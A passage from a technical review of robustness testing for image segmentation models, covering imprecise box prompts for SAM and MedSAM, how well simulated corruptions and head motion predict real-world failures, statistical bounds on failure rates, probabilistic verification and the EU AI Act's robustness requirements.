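Smaller errors can have mixed effects. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Inspiring the Next Generation of Segment Anything Models*, moved each edge of the box by up to 10% of the box's shorter side. On photographs with one prominent object, the main score was 3% lower for SAM and 8% lower for SAM 2 than with ideal boxes. On photographs of industrial defects, a pixel-level precision score fell by 22% for SAM but rose by 28% for SAM 2.

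Moving each edge of a box separately simulates a different kind of error from shifting and scaling the whole box. If the four edges move independently, and each is equally likely to move inward or outward, all four move outward in only one box in 16, but a person who draws loose boxes places all four too far out nearly every time.

### Position and size tested separately

If noise changes a box's position and size together, the results don't show which change causes the harm. Lazo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters is the Prompt*, varied them separately on chest CT scans with 1,186 lung nodules. They tested SAM, SAM 2 and two versions trained on medical images, MedSAM and MedSAM2. In one experiment they moved every edge of the box between 3 pixels inwards and 9 pixels outwards, and in the other they shifted the centre by 1 to 9 pixels.

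A box smaller than the nodule lowered Dice when the models segmented one slice at a time, but the trend reversed when SAM 2 and MedSAM2 processed whole scans. Boxes larger than the nodule generally lowered Dice, although MedSAM's average stayed above 0.7. MedSAM2 was the least sensitive to shifts of the centre, perhaps because its training included prompts from several people for the same object.

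An error of a given number of pixels is proportionally larger for a smaller nodule. Moving every edge outwards by 9 pixels makes a box 10 pixels wide almost eight times as large in area, but a box 40 pixels wide only about twice as large. Moving every edge inwards by 3 pixels erases a box 6 pixels wide, which corresponds to a nodule of about 4 mm at a typical pixel size of 0.7 mm. Results would be easier to apply if they were reported by nodule size, with the error as a share of the width.

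With ideal prompts on single slices, the four models in the perturbation tests had Dice scores between 0.79 and 0.89 when given a box. When given a point, MedSAM2 scored 0.80, but the other three scored only 0.10 to 0.13. A model that scores 0.10 with an ideal point can hardly score lower, so a flat sensitivity curve would not show that it is robust. A point can also fail more abruptly than a box, because a shift of a few pixels can move it off a small nodule and onto something else.

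### Training with varied boxes

Developers can train a model on imprecise boxes so that it depends less on exact ones. Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *When Adaptation Hurts*, trained MedSAM further on images of skin lesions, using either tight boxes, boxes enlarged by a fixed 20 pixels, or boxes enlarged by a random amount of up to 100 pixels. They then tested it with enlargements of up to 200 pixels, on images 1,024 pixels wide. When they retrained both the image encoder and the part that draws the mask, the Dice scores were:

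| Boxes in training | Skin, tight box | Skin, 200 pixels | Mammograms, 50 pixels | Mammograms, 200 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0.961 | 0.712 | 0.562 | 0.171 |
| Enlarged by 20 pixels | 0.956 | 0.720 | 0.571 | 0.171 |
| Enlarged by 0 to 100 pixels | 0.945 | 0.839 | 0.538 | 0.158 |

On skin images, training with varied boxes lowered Dice by 0.016 when the prompts were tight boxes and raised it by 0.128 when they were the loosest ones. The improvement extended to boxes enlarged twice as much as any in training. On mammograms, which the further training did not include, Dice fell below 0.2 when boxes were enlarged by 200 pixels, for the original MedSAM and for every training method in the study.

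Much of that collapse comes from the small size of the lesions in the mammograms. An enlargement of 200 pixels adds 152% to the area of an average box in the skin test, but 1,328% in the mammograms. It is fairer to compare the skin results at 200 pixels with the mammogram results at 50 pixels, where the box area grows by 193%. At these enlargements, the network trained with the fixed enlargement loses 0.235 on mammograms and 0.236 on skin, relative to tight boxes. By this measure, unfamiliar images did not make it more sensitive to a loose box.

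Training with varied boxes did not help on the mammograms, however. It reduced the drop in score at 50 pixels to 0.160, but only because the score with tight boxes had fallen from 0.805 to 0.698. At 50 pixels, the network trained with varied boxes still had the lowest score of the three, and its flatter curve was lower throughout the tested range. The study tested only boxes that were too large, so it provides no evidence about boxes that cut into a lesion.

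### What scores from tight boxes can show

A tight box is derived from the reference mask, so it gives the model the object's exact width and height. If the object is an upright rectangle, the box is identical to the mask. For a perfectly round lung nodule, filling in the tight box would give a Dice score of 0.88, about the same as SAM and SAM 2 achieved with ideal boxes in the nodule study. Real nodules are less regular, so the models probably did better than filling in the box would have, but the box still accounts for part of a high score. Testers should report the filled box's score alongside the model's.

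Scores from tight boxes measure how well a model can outline an object whose extent is already known, and they are a fixed baseline for measuring the effect of errors. They are not an upper limit, since the original MedSAM scored 0.907 on skin lesions with tight boxes and 0.921 with boxes 20 pixels looser. They also do not show which model will work best for real users, as FLIP's fall in the ranking demonstrates.

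To choose a model for a particular clinic or detector, the tester needs a sample of the boxes that the clinic's staff or the detector will produce. For each box, the tester can record how far the four edges lie from the tightest box around the object, as fractions of the object's width and height, and apply these errors to other objects of similar size. Keeping the four errors from each box together preserves any tendency to draw boxes too large or too far to one side, which independent random noise would lose.

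## Whether simulated errors behave like real ones

A hospital that collects boxes from its own staff is testing a segmenter with real errors. Most stress tests use errors made on a computer instead, and their results are useful only if real errors have similar effects. Agreement between the two can have three strengths:

- The simulation ranks segmenters in the same order as real errors do.
- It predicts how much a segmenter's score falls.
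- It predicts which images the segmenter fails on.

Simulated errors are good enough for choosing between networks if they rank the networks in the same order as real errors would. A hospital deciding whether a segmenter is accurate enough needs them to reduce accuracy by as much as real errors would. To know in advance which scans a doctor should check, it needs them to make the segmenter fail on the same scans.

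Simulated errors can reproduce some effects of real errors but not others. Suppose three segmenters have Dice scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 under simulated errors, and 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 under real ones. The simulation ranks them correctly and the correlation is 1, but every real score is 0.30 lower than predicted. Or suppose a segmenter fails on 10 of 100 scans under simulated errors and on 10 of the same 100 under real ones, but only one scan fails in both cases. The simulation gets the failure rate right, but it identifies the failing scans no better than chance.

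A realistic appearance guarantees none of the three. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting networks, adjusted its synthetic rain and snow until two measured properties of each fell within the range of most real photographs of rain or snow. *CrowdCC* notes that this doesn't test whether networks would rank in the same order in natural weather.

### Street scenes in bad weather

The most direct evidence about ranking segmenters comes from driving. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather. They scored each network on Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, and again on ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The paper lists 26 combinations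 of network design and backbone (the part that extracts features) for Cityscapes. Across these networks, the correlations between synthetic and real mean IoU were:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The average synthetic score accounts for 58% of the variance in the real score (0.759²), while brightness accounts for only 7% of the variance at night. If the 26 networks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fog correlation would run from about −0.04 to 0.65, so synthetic fog may be useless for ranking. The interval for snow would run from 0.72 to 0.94. The true intervals are probably wider because many of the networks are closely related, including six that are different sizes of one design, SegFormer.

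Visual realism was again a poor guide to how well a simulated error predicted performance in real conditions. Synthetic snow ranked networks well even though, as the paper notes, it looks different from real snow. Synthetic frost, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice on the image, predicted scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

A larger benchmark from the same group, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), covers 76 segmenters and repeats the ACDC comparison for those trained on Cityscapes. It concludes that researchers need not "go into the wild" to photograph such conditions. That conclusion is too strong given the results for fog and night. On clean images, network designs ranked similarly on Cityscapes and ADE20K, a collection of more varied scenes, but scores under the worst corruption were only weakly correlated between the two datasets. A ranking under simulated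 errors may therefore not hold for another type of image, even when the simulation is identical.

The ACDC comparison used only level 3 of five severity levels, and that level doesn't correspond to any measured amount of snow, so the comparison doesn't test the size of the loss. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), severity scales also differ between benchmarks, and the same nominal level may affect models differently.

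### Robustness or general quality

A good network tends to score well on everything, so two test scores can be highly correlated even if neither measures robustness. Suppose networks differ in general quality with a standard deviation of 5 points of mean IoU. Each one's score under synthetic corruption also has a part of its own with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and so does its score in real weather, and these two parts are unrelated. The correlation between the scores is then

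5² / (5² + 2.8²) = 0.76

which is the value that Agnihotri and colleagues found for the average. In this invented case the corruptions reveal nothing that a test on clean images would miss. Their study correlates the scores themselves, without first subtracting what each network's clean score would predict, so it can't rule this out.

An older study of image classification did subtract it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. They defined a network's effective robustness as

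ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ its accuracy on the changed images, and β(acc₁) the accuracy on the changed images that is typical of ordinary networks with the same acc₁. The team calculated ρ for synthetic corruptions, and again for ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating the procedure behind the original test set. Across the networks that had special training or extra data, the two values of ρ had a correlation of only 0.24. For adversarial attacks the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

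ImageNetV2 contains no added fog, blur or noise for the corruptions to imitate, so this result is weaker evidence against synthetic tests in general than it is often taken to be. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that a particular corruption might still predict a particular natural change. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) tested a closer match, using real blurry photographs. Every method that helped on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C also helped on the real blur, but the comparison covered only four main methods and didn't test whether the gains were equally large.

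Someone who only wants the best segmenter for snow doesn't need to know why scores on simulated snow predict scores on real snow. But if scores on clean images predict the real scores equally well, the stress test was unnecessary.

### When the simulation picks the wrong model

Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, asked whether a simulation would lead an engineer to choose the same model as real conditions would. They compared two trained camera trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, which work out a camera's path from its video. They tested both on altered versions of one drive and then on real drives in different weather.

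The choice depended on how the team made the simulated weather. With simple image filters, such as blur or a change of brightness, DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 comparisons. With effects that use the depth or physical structure of the scene, such as fog that thickens with distance, DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33. For the comparison with real drives, the team combined two effects at a time and averaged over five severities. The table gives DROID-SLAM's lead, which is how much smaller its position error was:

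| Simulated | Real | Simulated lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast change | Rainy afternoon | 17.96 m | 16.40 m |
| Fog and contrast change | Winter morning | 2.27 m | 5.15 m |
| Brightness and contrast change | Cloudy evening | 5.51 m | −10.85 m |

The simulation pointed to the right tracker in rain and winter but the wrong one in the evening. This is weak evidence of agreement, since random guessing would be right at least two times out of three half the time. The real data for each condition also come from a single drive, on a different route from the simulated one, so the close match in rain may be luck. Thomas and colleagues say that none of their simulations predicts the absolute error.

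The failure in the evening is more informative because brightness was also the weakest predictor in the ACDC study. A filter that changes every pixel by the same rule doesn't reproduce the other differences between dark and bright scenes. In the dark, camera images are noisier, longer exposures blur anything that moves, and headlights light some parts of the scene far more than others.

### Real and simulated head motion

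Head motion allows a stricter test because volunteers can move on purpose. In *Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data*, Olsson, Millward and colleagues (2024) used MRI scans of 148 people, most of whom were scanned once while lying still, once while nodding five times and once while nodding ten times. The team added simulated motion to the still scans using two methods. Like the simulation by Shaw and colleagues, both methods combine k-space data from several head positions.

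One simulation used the standard function of TorchIO, an augmentation package, which turns the head by up to 15 degrees about all three axes at random times. The other was based on the real scans, so the head only nodded, at evenly spaced times, and the ghosts and ripples appeared along the direction set by the scanner's order of recording. Six programs then outlined the cerebral cortex, and the team compared each outline with the same program's outline on the still scan.

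| Simulation | Simulated minus real Dice, 5 nods | Simulated minus real Dice, 10 nods |
|---|---|---|
| Random movements | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Known movement and scan order | +0.05 | +0.02 |

The random simulation was far too harsh, and the informed one was slightly too mild. Olsson and colleagues call the informed version reasonably realistic, which is fair for the average loss. However, the averages cover only five programs. They exclude BrainSuite, which failed to process most of the scans with real motion, and such failures would certainly matter to a hospital.

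The close match in Dice may also be partly fitted rather than predicted, because the team may have chosen the nodding angle by looking at the real scans. Nobody had recorded how far the volunteers nodded, so the team set the angle to 15 degrees empirically.

Agreement for individual people was much weaker. On three measures of image quality, the informed simulation accounted for 23% to 24% of the variance in the real scans, compared with 2% to 6% for the random one. Part of the informed simulation's share arises simply because ten nods usually do more damage than five. The simulation gave everyone the same nod, but the volunteers evidently nodded differently, and for some of them five nods did more damage than ten. Predicting the worst scans would have required measuring each person's movement.

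Of the six programs, SynthSeg+ had the smallest drop in Dice score under both real and simulated motion. This is encouraging, but six programs are too few to properly test whether simulated motion ranks programs as real motion does. SynthSeg+ also draws a thicker, smoother cortex than the others, which may be why motion changes its masks so little.

### Software that corrects motion

Simulated motion can also make motion-correction software look better than it is. This software tries to estimate how the head moved and reconstruct the image that a still head would have given. In *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction*, Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025) released PMoC3D, a dataset of scans from eight people, each scanned once while still and at least three times while moving. It includes the scanner's raw data, which Olsson and colleagues did not have.

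The team chose eight scans with severe real motion and made eight with simulated motion that looked about equally bad. It corrected all 16 with the same method, MotionTTT, and paired each real scan with each simulated one. A judge then compared the corrected scans in each pair without knowing which was real. In 75% of the 64 pairs, the real scan clearly had more artefacts left, and in the other 25% the two were similar. The percentage is uncertain because it comes from 16 scans and one judge.

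The likely reason is that the simulation and the correction method make similar assumptions. The scanner recorded its data in 52 batches. MotionTTT estimates a head position for each batch, and the simulation moves the head only between batches. In a real scan, the head can also move during a batch, the brain pulses with the heartbeat, and movement disturbs the scanner's magnetic field. MotionTTT could therefore describe almost all of the motion effects in the simulated scans. A segmenter doesn't try to undo the motion, so a simplified simulation may not help it as much.

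Wang and colleagues still consider simulated motion useful for comparing methods. They also found that real scans can be the less reliable test when motion is mild. One corrected scan looked cleaner than the still scan used as its reference, which had faint ripples. A simulation has an exact reference, so researchers can measure small losses that a real pair of scans would hide.

### How all these results can hold

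| Study | Task | Ranking | Size of loss | Which cases fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Segmenting street scenes | Good on average, poor for fog and night | Not tested | Not tested |
| Taori and colleagues | Classifying photographs | Poor after allowing for accuracy | Not tested | Not tested |
| Thomas and colleagues | Camera tracking | Right in two of three conditions | Not predicted | Not tested |
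| Olsson and colleagues | Segmenting the cortex | Same program most robust | Close, given the details of the movement | Weak, and tested only on image quality |
| Wang and colleagues | Correcting motion | Not measured | Too optimistic | Not tested |

The studies cover different tasks and mostly tested different strengths of agreement, so they contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Effects that the simulator leaves out can also spoil one strength and spare another. Let S(m, i) be the score of model m on image i under simulated errors and R(m, i) its score under real ones, and suppose that

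R(m, i) = S(m, i) − c − dₘ − eᵢ

Here c is the average extra loss from everything the simulator leaves out, dₘ is the part that depends on the model, and eᵢ is the part that depends on the image. Both dₘ and eᵢ average to zero.

The drop in a model's score under simulated error can differ from the drop under real error. Part of that difference is the same for every model, part is specific to the model, and part varies from image to image. The shared part doesn't affect how the models rank. Two models swap places only if their model-specific parts differ by more than their simulated scores do. The predicted size of a model's drop is off by the sum of the shared and model-specific parts, and predictions of which images it will fail on are wrong where the image-specific part is large.

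In motion correction, the average gap between simulated and real results appears to be large, since even a good method left more artefacts in the real scans. Evening light seems to have affected the two trackers differently, so the gap differed between them. In the nodding scans, the average gap was small once the simulation copied the movement, but individual scans varied widely because people nodded differently. A correlation of 0.759 across segmenters is compatible with any average error in the predicted loss, because adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the correlation.

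### Checking a simulator against real recordings

None of these studies tested a plain shift or a wrong scale in a segmenter's input. Yet simulations of these errors are among the easiest to validate, because a tester can produce the real errors on purpose. Three kinds of recording are useful, and each can expose mistakes the others miss.

The simplest check uses a phantom, an object of known size and shape. The tester photographs or scans it in its correct position, then again after moving it by, for example, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 mm on a precise stage. The tester applies the same displacements to the first image in software and compares the results. Since the true error is known, any difference beyond noise comes from the rule that alters the image. The simulation by Georgalis and colleagues left out the fact that the near end of a turned block looks taller, which turning a block of wax by 5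 degrees in front of the rocket camera would have shown. But a segmenter trained on livers may not recognise a plastic cylinder, so a phantom is better for testing the altered image than the mask.

To test the mask, the tester needs real subjects with deliberate errors. Kemenczky, Vakli and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of head motion-induced artefacts*, scanned 110 people at rest and while they nodded five or ten times, and five radiologists graded the quality of the images. For cameras, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a similar approach, with 202,000 photographs taken by a real camera while the researchers varied the light and the camera's settings. Combining the lessons of these studies gives the following design:

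1. Record each subject twice without any deliberate error.
2. Record the same subject with deliberate errors of several sizes, and measure each error independently, for example with a camera that tracks the head.
3. Apply each measured error to the subject's first error-free image with the simulator.
4. Run several segmenters on all the images, and compare their ranking, their average loss and the images on which they fail.

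Olsson and colleagues had to align each real-motion mask with the still scan before comparing them, which can change a few pixels along the edge of a structure as thin as the cortex. A simulated scan is made from the still scan, so it needs no alignment. Some of the drop in Dice score with real motion may therefore come from alignment rather than motion. Comparing the still scan with a second one, aligned to the first, would show how much, but this second scan is easy to overlook.

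The tester should also decide beforehand how to group the real recordings, because the grouping may affect how the models rank under real errors, and a simulation can't match several different rankings at once. Kemenczky and colleagues grouped scans by the radiologists' grades and found that trained networks gave more consistent masks than FreeSurfer, an older program. Olsson and colleagues grouped scans by the number of nods and found that FastSurfer, one of those networks, was not much better than FreeSurfer.

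Deliberate errors show whether the simulator handles an error of a given size correctly, but not how often such errors occur. For that, the tester needs ordinary repeat scans, made without asking anyone to move. If the error in each scan is independent and has variance σ², the difference between two scans has variance 2σ². So if the simulation gives an organ's volume a standard deviation of 2 ml, two real scans should differ with a standard deviation of 2.8 ml. If they actually differ with a standard deviation of 4 ml, the real variance per scan is 8 ml² instead of 4 ml², and the simulation is missing half of it. Errors common to both scans cancel in the difference, so detecting a scanner that always stretches the image by 3% would require a phantom.

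In *Assessing robustness of radiomic features by image perturbation*, Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues (2019) compared real and simulated error in 4,032 features, numbers that describe an outlined tumour, such as its volume or texture. They called a feature robust if it hardly changed between repeated scans. In 31 lung cancer patients scanned twice within 15 minutes, 57% of the features were robust. When the team instead added noise to a single scan, 95% appeared robust. In 19 patients with head and neck cancer, the figures were 14% with repeated scans and 97% with added noise.

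Combining shifts or rotations with changes to the outline worked much better. Fewer than 2% of all features passed the simulated test but clearly failed the real one. They made up a larger share of the features that passed, because few passed at all. With one such combination, about one in nine of the features that passed in the head and neck group had failed the real repeat. In the lung group, only 34% of features passed with the same combination, so the simulated test was stricter than the real scans. Real repeat scans are rare because they take up scanner time, and a second CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation.

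A fair test of whether a simulation predicts the right cases also needs a realistic upper limit, which repeat scans can provide. Suppose a segmenter fails on 10 of 100 people who nod during a scan, and the simulation correctly predicts 6 of those failures. If the same people nod during a second scan and the segmenter fails again on only 7 of the 10, the simulation has predicted the original failures almost as well as a second real scan.

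Finally, the tester should tune the simulator on some volunteers and evaluate it on others. For example, the tester could adjust the angle of the simulated nod using half of the volunteers, then test the simulation's predictions on the other half.

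## What a passed test shows about reliability in deployment

Suppose a hospital has checked its simulator against real recordings, and a segmenter then passes the stress test. The tester added simulated errors to the scans of 50 patients, and every outline stayed within the limit that the doctors had set. To conclude that the segmenter will be reliable on future patients, the hospital needs five premises:

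1. The error model covers the errors that occur in use.
2. The test images resemble the images in use.
3. The score tracks what the user needs from the outline.
4. The sample is large enough.
5. The test included errors acting together.

Passing the test is no evidence for the first three, because the segmenter would have passed whether or not they were true. The last two concern the test's design, so anyone with a full description of the test can check them.

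### Errors, images and scores outside the test

A tester can only simulate errors that someone has thought of. A hospital that tests for tilt, noise and wrong headers learns nothing about a loose cable that puts stripes across one scan in fifty. Nobody can show that a list of errors is complete, but the hospital can work out how much a gap could matter. Let F be the failure rate in the test and u the share of images in use whose errors lie outside the error model. Even if the segmenter fails on every one of those images, its overall failure rate is at most

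(1 − u) F + u

With F = 1.5% and u = 2%, the limit is 3.5%. Halving F lowers it to 2.7%, while halving u lowers it to 2.5%, so the hospital gains more here from looking for errors missing from the simulator than from improving the segmenter. The value of u has to come from real records, such as repeat scans and fault reports. Errors that the simulator imitates badly also count towards u.

The failure rate also depends on the mix of cases. If a segmenter fails on 1% of large tumours and 10% of small ones, its failure rate is 2.8% on a test set where a fifth of the tumours are small, but 5.5% at a clinic where half are. The clinic can correct for this by weighting the two rates by its own mix, as long as the test contained enough tumours of each size. Weighting can't correct for a group that the test left out, such as children when the test included only adults.

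A mask can also score well enough to pass even though its user would reject it. For example, an outline of a large tumour can have a Dice score of 0.95 and still leave out the part next to the spinal cord. To measure how often this happens, testers can define failure by what the user does with the outline, then have users review a sample of the masks that passed. If a doctor reviews 100 of them and rejects 4, about 4% of all passes are unusable (95% confidence interval 1% to 10%), even if the score-based test found no failures.

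### How many cases a test contains

If a segmenter fails on a share p of all cases, the probability that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%. For 50 cases

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

So if the true failure rate were above 5.8%, a test of this size would have revealed at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The bound shrinks slowly as the test grows:

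| Independent cases, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure among the 50 cases would raise the bound to 9.1%.

Altering each scan many times produces more images but no more independent cases. The study of head and neck tumours by Schanne and colleagues used 36 altered versions of each of 50 patients' scans, or 1,800 images. If none had failed, treating them as 1,800 independent cases would give an upper bound of 0.17% on the failure rate, which is too low.

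Without further assumptions, testing more altered versions of the same scans does not lower the upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose the segmenter fails on every altered scan of some patients, perhaps because of an unusual anatomy, and on no altered scan of the rest. If 5.8% of patients are in the first group, a random sample of 50 patients has a 5% chance of including none of them. Another million altered versions of those 50 patients' scans would not reveal the problem, so the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate would still be 5.8%.

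The extra versions are useful for finding occasional failures on patients in the test. If the segmenter fails on a particular patient in 3% of draws, a single draw will probably miss this, but 100 draws will include at least one failure 95% of the time.

Patients can also be too similar to count as separate cases. If all 50 were scanned on the same machine, the test covers 50 patients but only one scanner, so it can't usefully bound how often the segmenter fails when a hospital buys a different model of scanner.

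These bounds use only the number of failures, not how narrowly each mask passed. If the limit on edge error is 2 mm, 50 masks with errors of around 0.5 mm are more reassuring than 50 with errors of 1.9 mm, so a tester should report the errors as well as the count. Using the errors to predict rare failures could justify a less strict bound, but it requires assuming that large errors follow the same pattern as small ones. That assumption fails if the segmenter misses an object entirely or its score drops abruptly at some noise level. The strict bound still holds then, because it assumes only that the test cases are independent and come from the population in question.

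### Weighting failures by how often errors occur

A failure rate also depends on how the tester combines errors of different sizes. Take a segmenter that compares Sentinel-2 images from different dates, and suppose that it fails more often as the misregistration grows. The failure rates below are invented, and the frequencies are the published ones for Sentinel-2A:

| Offset | Frequency | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
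|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 pixels | 58% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 to 1 pixel | 35% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 1 to 1.5 pixels | 6% | 10% | 0.60% |
| more than 1.5 pixels | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |

The contributions add up to about 1.5%. If the four error sizes were weighted equally, the total would be (0.1 + 1 + 10 + 50) / 4, or about 15%. A mapping agency that can accept a 3% failure rate would use the segmenter at 1.5% but reject it at 15%. With Sentinel-2B's error frequencies, the same segmenter has a failure rate of 2.1%, so a passed test applies to a network paired with a particular instrument.

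Offsets above one pixel occur in only 7% of Sentinel-2A images but account for almost three quarters of the failures. The overall failure rate is therefore sensitive to small mistakes in how often large offsets are assumed to occur. If the share of offsets above 1.5 pixels were 2% instead of 1%, with the difference taken from the smallest offsets, the overall failure rate would rise from 1.5% to 2.0%.

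With 1,000 different scenes, testing the same number in each row and weighting the results afterwards lowers the standard error of the total to 0.28 percentage points, from 0.39 when offsets are drawn at random.

This weighting assumes that offset size is unrelated to scene difficulty, which may be false. Suppose all offsets of 1 to 1.5 pixels occur in mountains, where the segmenter fails on 30% of images with such an offset instead of the average 10%. That row then contributes 1.8% and the total becomes 2.7%. A tester who knows where the large offsets occur should add them to images from those places.

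The total is also a long-run average, and failures may come in clusters. If a fault displaces a thousand images by two pixels, the segmenter in this example will fail on about 500 of them at once. An agency measuring yearly forest loss might tolerate this, but one that must map a flood that week could not.

### Errors acting together

Testing one error at a time can miss a failure that occurs only when two errors are present together. Testing every combination is difficult because there are so many. With six kinds of error, each either absent or present at one of three severities, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, most of which will never occur.

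The Monte Carlo method draws all the errors together for each test case. Its precision depends on the number of independent cases, not the number of error types, so adding another type doesn't make the test longer. Combinations of errors also appear about as often as they would in use, provided the tester has described how the errors depend on each other.

When a segmenter fails only on rare combinations of errors, its estimated failure rate depends heavily on how often the test draws those errors together. Suppose it fails only when a scan is both badly tilted and badly blurred, and each problem affects 1% of scans. If the two are independent, they coincide in one scan in 10,000. If both happen because the patient is in pain and can't lie still, they may coincide in nearly one scan in 100. Drawing them independently could therefore underestimate the failure rate by a factor of nearly 100.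 Counting how often the two occur together in a few thousand old scans would reveal this, and it requires no masks.

### Equal scores, different networks

A passed test applies only to the trained weights that were tested. Suppose the liver lies in the same part of the frame in every training scan and every ordinary test scan. A network can then score equally well whether it finds the liver by texture and edges alone or partly by position, and two networks trained on the same data may learn different methods. If a badly aimed scan shifts the liver 20 pixels, a network that uses only texture and edges will still follow it, but one that relies partly on position may cut part of it off.

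D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of the classifier ResNet50 that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied at least ten times as much on some kinds of corrupted photographs. They found a similar problem in networks that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. Copies that did equally well on familiar cameras differed more on a type of camera absent from the training data.

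These networks were classifiers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in segmentation models. But segmentations from the three copies of nnU-Net that Shet and colleagues trained differed more on corrupted brain scans than on clean ones, which suggests the same mechanism.

A passed stress test no longer applies once the model is retrained, even if the developer changes only the random seed and the ordinary test score stays the same. Because stress-test results vary between copies trained this way, a developer can also train 20 and keep the one that does best. That copy's score is partly luck, so the developer has to confirm it on cases not used to choose it.

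### What probabilistic verification guarantees

Formal verification tries to prove that no error in a given set can change a network's output. According to Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, exact proofs of this kind don't scale to segmenters, which are too large and complex. Their method provides a probabilistic guarantee instead. It works on one image at a time:

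1. Define a set of altered versions of the image, for example by adding noise patterns whose strengths have fixed limits.
2. Choose a probability distribution over that set.
3. Draw a first batch of altered images, run the segmenter on them, and enclose all its raw scores in a convex shape.
4. Draw a second batch of m images and measure how far their scores fall outside the shape.
5. Sort these m distances, pick the one at rank ℓ, and enlarge the shape accordingly.

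The guarantee has two levels. Coverage is the probability that a new altered image, drawn from the same distribution, gives scores inside the enlarged shape. Confidence is the probability that the second batch was good enough for the promised coverage to hold. If the chosen distance is the largest one (ℓ = m), the confidence for a coverage of 1 − ε is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ

The calculation is the same as for the 50 patients. With 50 draws, the coverage is 94.2% at 95% confidence. Altered images are far easier to obtain than new patients, so the test can use many more draws. With 8,000 draws, which take about seven minutes at 0.05 seconds per run, the coverage is 99.9% at 99.97% confidence.

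Putting all the scores in a single shape matters because a mask has many pixels. If a method guaranteed each pixel separately, with a 0.1% chance of error, the chances for the 262,144 pixels of a 512-by-512 image could add up to more than 1, leaving no guarantee for the mask as a whole.

The method uses the enlarged shape to calculate a range of scores for each class at each pixel. Suppose the segmenter originally marked a pixel as liver. If its liver score stays between 2.1 and 3.0 and its background score between 0.5 and 1.8, liver always scores higher and the pixel counts as robust. If the background score could reach 2.4, the ranges overlap and the pixel counts as unknown. If another class always scores higher than liver, the pixel is non-robust. An unknown pixel may still be stable, because the shape can be larger than necessary. Hashemi and colleagues designed their method to reduce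 this excess, and report that it did so on street scenes and medical images.

The guarantee covers only altered versions of that one image, drawn from that one distribution. It doesn't extend to the next patient, so 8,000 draws on one scan can't replace testing on 299 patients. Although the paper calls the altered images adversarial, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker, who could search for an image in the 0.1% that the coverage leaves out. A robust pixel's label is stable but not necessarily correct.

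Testing for position errors requires a different set of altered images. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel turns some pixels from dark to bright, so a set limited to small brightness changes excludes such shifts. The statistical step works for any distribution the tester can sample, including a satellite's measured offsets. But a good segmenter should change the class of some pixels when the image moves, so the tester would have to shift the scores back before comparing them, or apply the same sorting step to a single number such as the edge error in millimetres.

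### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be robust. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) summarises Article 15 as requiring an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and as much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Article 15 gives no metrics or limits.

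It also doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of the second group. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

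Many of the segmenters in earlier sections may never fall under Article 15. According to the amending regulation, AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety isn't a safety component, which probably excludes a network that detects cosmetic defects in steel strip. For machinery, the AI requirements will move into the EU's machinery law. The same could happen for medical devices. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, TÜV-Verband (2026) warned in September that a reform of the medical device rules might take these devices out of the AI Act.

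Standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially referenced, gets a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* explains that public authorities then have to prove that the product breaks the rules. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

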